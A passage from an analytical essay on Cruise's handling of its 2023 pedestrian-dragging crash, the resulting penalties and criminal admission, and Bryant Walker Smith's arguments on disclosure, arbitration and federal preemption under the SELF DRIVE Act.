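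This is persuasive about the morning of October 3 but much less so about the days that followed, because people at Cruise knew the briefings had gone wrong. Wood apologized for his connection as soon as the DMV meeting ended. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and one remembered the words "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask." The firm said that such relief "does not establish intent to deceive in the first instance." That is correct, but Cruise could have fixed the problem that afternoon with one phone call. It uploaded the full video for the DMV ten days later, after the department asked for footage.

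The defense fails for the press, because Cruise showed reporters the clip it meant to show. Smith was therefore right to base his accusation on what the press saw and to leave open whether Cruise also deceived the agencies.

### The federal admission and the penalties

The first penalty came from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the CPUC accused Cruise of withholding a full account for 15 days and then misleading the public by claiming to have "proactively shared information." Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. A CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, the maximum according to Claims Journal (2024), and agreed to provide additional collision reports. The commission accepted the modified settlement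 on June 20, 2024, according to its *CPED Monthly Activity Report June 2024* (2024).

The penalty does little to settle whether Cruise meant to mislead the commission, because under the commission's rules a company can mislead it by omission without intending to. According to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024), the commission turned down a request from San Francisco's transportation agency for an independent inquiry and instead relied on the report Cruise had paid for.

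NHTSA's case concerned the written reports. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 26, 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million and had to submit a plan for reporting crashes properly. For two years, which NHTSA could extend to three, it also had to meet the agency every quarter and report regularly on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four that lacked necessary details about its automated driving system. Those crashes were at low speed and involved no severe injuries, but the missing details suggest that the omissions of October 2023 were partly a habit, which supports Smith's view that a company's character matters more than a single failure.

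In a criminal case, Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024 for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company paid a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors pursue the charge if it breaks the terms. It had to cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance program and report on the program every year. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and parting with the employees it held responsible. Courthouse News headlined its report *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

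This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier. The conflict may be partly due to wording, since a person can intend to influence an investigation without intending to deceive anyone. Companies also accept charges to avoid a trial, and the announcement does not identify whose intent was at issue. Even so, Cruise can no longer describe the false report as an innocent oversight.

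The prosecutors also accepted part of Cruise's defense, that its employees had tried to show NHTSA the dragging but technical difficulties had prevented it. The admission settles the question Smith had left open, but only for one written report and not for the DMV meeting. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of what GM had invested in Cruise.

Smith returned to the case in his February 2026 answers to the Senate. He defined lying as "intentionally concealing, manipulating, and misrepresenting information," then introduced Cruise and Tesla as companies that had been, "at best, sloppy" with safety data. That wording allows that the companies may have lied without claiming that they did. He was less careful when he wrote that Cruise shared a video with regulators and some journalists but "did not show, and did not mention" the dragging. That is true of the journalists,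 but NHTSA says it had the full video the day after the crash.

### Cruise against the candor and mitigation duties

Smith made few explicit judgments about Cruise. He said that it intentionally misled the public, that its redactions were "not the mark of a trustworthy company," and that its handling of data was sloppy at best. Cruise looks worse when his duty of candor is applied to its dealings with each audience. On October 3, nobody from Cruise told any outside audience about the dragging without being asked. The city officials learned of it because the video played properly and they asked. Cruise did better with them than with anyone else, but it still failed to meet the duty, which includes disclosing facts nobody has asked about.

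The other relevant duty is to mitigate harms "promptly, fully, and publicly," and Cruise's record on it is more mixed. Cruise recalled the software in its whole fleet, announced the recall and published the Quinn report, though it kept the terms of its settlement with the woman confidential. But it took most of these steps after the DMV had suspended its permits.

Cruise could have grounded its fleet much sooner. At 12:40 p.m. on October 3, its engineering and safety teams asked senior leaders whether to do so until they could improve the detection of people very close to or underneath a vehicle. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, given the fleet's overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case." The decision was defensible on the odds, since even at the higher crash rate Cruise later estimated, another such crash was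 unlikely within the next few weeks. But the DMV, which could order the vehicles off the road, had finished its briefing that day without learning that one of them had dragged a woman 20 feet.

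## What Smith said should follow for regulators and other companies

When California suspended Cruise's permits, the company was also carrying passengers in Phoenix, Austin and Houston. Smith told Route Fifty that few states regulated automated vehicles as robustly as California, but that officials elsewhere could still act against Cruise under existing law. They could pull registrations, find a vehicle unsafe, or conclude that it had driven recklessly. They could also call in executives for what he called "some pretty harsh conversation."

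Smith cited Arizona as a precedent. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's automated driving there in 2018 after one of the company's test vehicles killed a pedestrian. Smith said it was unclear whether Ducey had the legal authority to do that, but Uber "saw the writing on the wall" and eventually gave up automated driving. The case is therefore a better precedent for political pressure than for law. A company that hopes to operate in many states gains little by proving in court that one governor exceeded his powers. Cruise did not test what other states could do, because it stopped its driverless cars everywhere in the same week that California acted.

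Smith predicted more scrutiny for other developers, such as Zoox and Motional, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding 'public trust'* (2023). He also told the newspaper that the crash might feed a narrative of automated vehicles and their makers "suffering and failing," as quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise Didn't Tell Anyone That A Woman Was Dragged 20 Feet*. He called this only "one possibility." Cruise did fail, as Uber's program had, but Waymo had driven 271 million miles by September 2026.

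### Cruise and Tesla in the 2026 answers

In February 2026, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Smith why crash victims need access to vehicle data. In his answer, Smith called Cruise and Tesla "at best, sloppy" and wrote that "dishonest companies do not belong on our roads," which was nearly the same as what he had said about Cruise in 2023. He then softened the accusation by quoting the maxim that one should not blame malice for what stupidity can explain, though he doubted the public would be so generous.

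"Sloppy" is milder than Smith's January 2024 accusation of intent. It is also milder than his evidence, since his footnote on Cruise refers to the federal announcement of the company's criminal admission. Perhaps the phrase is too mild for Cruise because it had to cover both companies.

Smith was right that Cruise did not mention the dragging to regulators. A senior Cruise executive also left it out of an email sent to the DMV's director the morning after the crash, according to Vice's *Cruise Exec Omitted Pedestrian Dragging In Summary of Self-Driving Car Incident*.

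Smith also wrote that Cruise did not show regulators the dragging. He was wrong about NHTSA, and the mistake matters for policy. If Cruise's main offense was hiding footage, the remedy is to give regulators the footage. But NHTSA already had it when Cruise filed a written report that omitted the dragging.

### What regulators need after a crash

In general, Smith demands that safety data be available and verifiable. He endorses the data recommendations of the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee, the federal panel he vice-chaired, rather than drafting his own reporting rule. The Tesla case shows why verification matters, since the company acknowledged having the data on its 2019 crash only after an outside expert had recovered them.

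The Cruise case shows that giving regulators access to video is not enough. The Quinn report, as condensed by the programmer Dan Luu, says Cruise took a "fundamentally flawed approach" by treating a video as a substitute for telling regulators the relevant facts. A good rule would require both the complete recording and a written account of everything the vehicle did until its final stop. Outsiders could then check one against the other, and a company would find it hard to blame a bad connection for anything missing from the written account.

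The written account is especially useful to an agency with few people to watch recordings. Smith said that NHTSA has about as many employees as a single Amazon warehouse, and that its automated driving team is smaller than the staff of a McDonald's restaurant. He called recent federal cuts to that team "particularly devastating."

Smith also sees a danger in how much data robotaxis collect about the streets they drive on. He warns that governments can get information from companies that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Automated driving companies have said they do not automatically comply with government requests for data, but Smith thinks public policy should settle the matter instead of each company's own policy. His argument therefore supports access for victims and crash investigators, but doesn't require opening every recording to the police.

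### Sensing what is under the vehicle

After the crash, Alain Kornhauser, who heads Princeton's autonomous vehicle engineering program, told the Los Angeles Times that probably nobody writing the code had thought about a person trapped under the car. He suggested mounting a camera there. Smith assumed that every developer would learn this lesson and redesign its vehicles to "directly or indirectly see and hear" what was beneath them. Then Waymo vehicles killed a cat and later a dog, and Smith said the circumstances "suggest I was wrong." He warned that the next victims could be children, and that someone could also hide a bomb in the undercarriage.

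The collisions with pets are suggestive evidence, but Smith gives no details of either one. A vehicle can detect an animal and still predict its movements badly, which would be a different fault from failing to detect it. Even without a camera underneath, Cruise's system could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, since it had tracked the woman before the impact and could have used that information to stay stopped. Smith's word "indirectly" allows for that solution.

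More broadly, Smith said that a company should learn more from a failure than how to prevent an exact repetition. He told the Senate, "One unforeseen risk points to many more foreseeable risks." He applied this standard to Waymo's part in the San Francisco gridlock of December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic signals.

Waymo published an explanation within days, saying that it had designed its system to handle individual signals failing, had not considered somewhat wider failures, and was now doing so. Cruise's leaders, by contrast, had decided within hours of the crash not to correct their public statement. Smith credited Waymo for its explanation but objected to its describing the power cut with phrases such as "an event of this magnitude." The outage had affected one part of one city, where only a couple of thousand automated vehicles were operating. An earthquake or a regional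 loss of cell service could be far worse, and might come when many more people depended on robotaxis.

Smith was right to give Waymo only partial credit. The company was candid about what had gone wrong, but it presented the outage as extraordinary, which made its lack of preparation look more excusable than it was.

### Settlements and forced arbitration

Cruise settled with the injured woman in 2024. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 726*, drawing on news reports, puts the payment at $8 million to $12 million. In his answers to senators, Smith noted that the terms "were kept from the public." In his Senate testimony earlier that month, he had called it a betrayal of trust to buy victims' silence and thereby mislead the public, though he did not name a company in that passage.

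It is unknown whether Cruise bought the woman's silence, because a confidential settlement may hide only the sum. She may have wanted privacy herself. The settlement also concealed little about the crash, since the DMV had already disclosed the dragging in its suspension order. Smith's objection is stronger against a settlement reached before anyone outside the company knows what happened. If Cruise had paid the woman for her silence in the week of the crash, the public would have had one less way to learn the facts.

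He is harsher about forced arbitration. An arbitration clause requires customers to give up the right to sue in advance and take any dispute to a private arbitrator. Many clauses also bar customers from joining together in a class action, and the US Supreme Court has held that the Federal Arbitration Act prevents states from outlawing those waivers. Smith argues that these clauses split a systemic failure into separate disputes, each too small to pursue or lacking evidence of a pattern, so the public may never learn that the pattern exists.

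Smith again used Tesla as an example, writing that the victims of the 2019 crash could sue only because they were not Tesla customers. Their case ended in a $243 million verdict, including $200 million in punitive damages, which a judge upheld in February 2026. The case also brought out the data that Tesla had said it did not have. If the victims had bought Teslas themselves, the dispute might have gone to an arbitrator, and the data might have stayed private.

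Arbitration clauses for robotaxis matter most to passengers, who have accepted a company's terms to get a ride, because pedestrians usually have no contract with the company. Smith says passengers with disabilities are in the weakest position, since someone who cannot drive has few alternatives if the terms are unacceptable. He thinks a trustworthy company could offer arbitration if the process were voluntary, transparent and open to review. Congress could restore the states' power to restrict arbitration, or protect people directly, as it did in 2022 for victims of sexual assault and harassment.

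### Who can order a vehicle off the road

Smith's main political demand is that Congress let states keep their power over automated vehicles. Smith told the Senate that NHTSA has authority over defects, but states can order unsafe vehicles and unsafe drivers, "human or otherwise," off the roads.

The Cruise case supports Smith. NHTSA received the full video 10 days before the DMV did, but the DMV took the driverless cars off the road, 11 days after getting the footage. Cruise's recall came in November, after those cars had stopped running. But according to Route Fifty, the DMV learned of the missing footage from federal investigators. Without them, the state would not have known it had a reason to use its power to suspend Cruise.

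The Cruise case supports state control less strongly from San Francisco's perspective. Smith wants communities to be able to set their own rules, including restrictions, and compares this power to a steam release valve on a boiler. San Francisco, where the woman was hurt, had no such power over Cruise. Federal restraint would protect California's authority but would not give the city any.

Smith's opponents want federal law to preempt, or displace, state or local law. The bill in dispute is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would be the first federal statute dedicated to automated vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that the bill would set federal safety standards, preempt state laws on automated vehicles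 and let manufacturers leave out steering wheels and other manual controls. An industry group that represents Waymo has pushed for the bill, and unions have resisted it.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the bill argue that national standards would fill a gap in safety law and get a life-saving technology onto the roads sooner. Representative Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee that handled the bill, said automated vehicles could save lives by reducing human error. According to Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, the bill's sponsor, Bob Latta, presented it as an answer to open questions about public and passenger safety. The Department of Transportation had already promised in 2025 to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers," according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*.

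There is a good practical argument for uniform rules across states, at least for hardware. A manufacturer cannot sensibly build a different car for each state, and federal law already stops states from setting their own design standards where a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance. Waymo has the money to deal with many governments, but a small developer may not. As Smith recognizes, delay also means more deaths if automated vehicles are safer.

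He replies that Congress should give the Department of Transportation instructions and funding before it restricts what states can do, and that many states would then gladly defer. He also rejects the claim that preemption is needed to compete with China, where a company must negotiate with each city where it wants to run vehicles without a safety driver. American companies can already choose between California, which some prefer for its certainty, and Texas, which others prefer for its flexibility, and Waymo operates in both states.

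Smith's strongest reply is that preemption may not bring the certainty its supporters want. He illustrates this with two Supreme Court cases about older cars. In 2000, the court ruled that a crash victim could not sue over a missing airbag, because federal rules had let automakers choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. In 2011, it ruled that another victim could sue over a missing lap-and-shoulder belt, although federal rules had let automakers choose a lap belt instead. Both cases arose under a statute that expressly preserved lawsuits, but it took decades to find out what its apparently simple wording meant.

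Smith asked the senators twelve questions about the SELF DRIVE Act's preemption language. One was whether a state could refuse to register an entire model of automated vehicle on the grounds that it is unroadworthy. The bill would also not let states bar manufacturers from putting vehicles into interstate commerce, and Smith asked whether a state would then have any authority over a manufacturer that runs a robotaxi service with its own vehicles. The DMV had regulated Cruise as a manufacturer, and Cruise ran its own service. If the bill had been law in 2023, Cruise could have argued in court that California had no power to suspend it.

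Poor drafting is only part of the difficulty. American law has traditionally left the design of vehicles to the federal government and the licensing of drivers to the states, but an automated driving system is part of the vehicle and also does the driving. Cruise's pullover maneuver was both a design choice that a federal standard might cover and dangerous driving for which a state would suspend a human's license. Any statute that assigns design to one government and driving to another will have to specify which one regulates that maneuver.

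Smith also wants firefighters to be able to move a disabled vehicle in an emergency using basic manual controls, because they may be wearing bulky gloves and unable to hear a remote assistant over the noise. In his reading, the bill could stop NHTSA from requiring such controls in robotaxis, and it is unclear whether a state or city could do so.

### The SELF DRIVE Act and disclosure

The bill has moved slowly. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, 2026, six days after Smith testified in the Senate. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had sponsored it with Latta, withdrew her support and voted no, although she still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law. The disputed points included preemption and data.

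The full House Energy and Commerce Committee sent 16 bills to the House on May 21 (*E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). They included a broader motor vehicle bill, which the committee approved 48 to 1, but not the SELF DRIVE Act. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in June that the broader bill had no major provisions on automated vehicles and that the SELF DRIVE Act was still the leading proposal. A separate transportation bill contained similar measures, focused on commercial vehicles.

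At that point, the bill had not changed what a company must disclose after a crash. It would require manufacturers to develop safety cases, which Smith has urged since 2016, but he asks whether the duty would apply only when a vehicle is new and whether states could still require updates. Even an up-to-date safety case is an argument about how a system should perform, so it cannot replace a prompt account of what a vehicle did in a particular crash.

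In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was meanwhile developing its own safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. These are closer to what Smith asked of Washington, since they would be federal rules for the driving itself. Such rules could forbid a vehicle from moving off with a person underneath it, but regulators would still need to know when one did.
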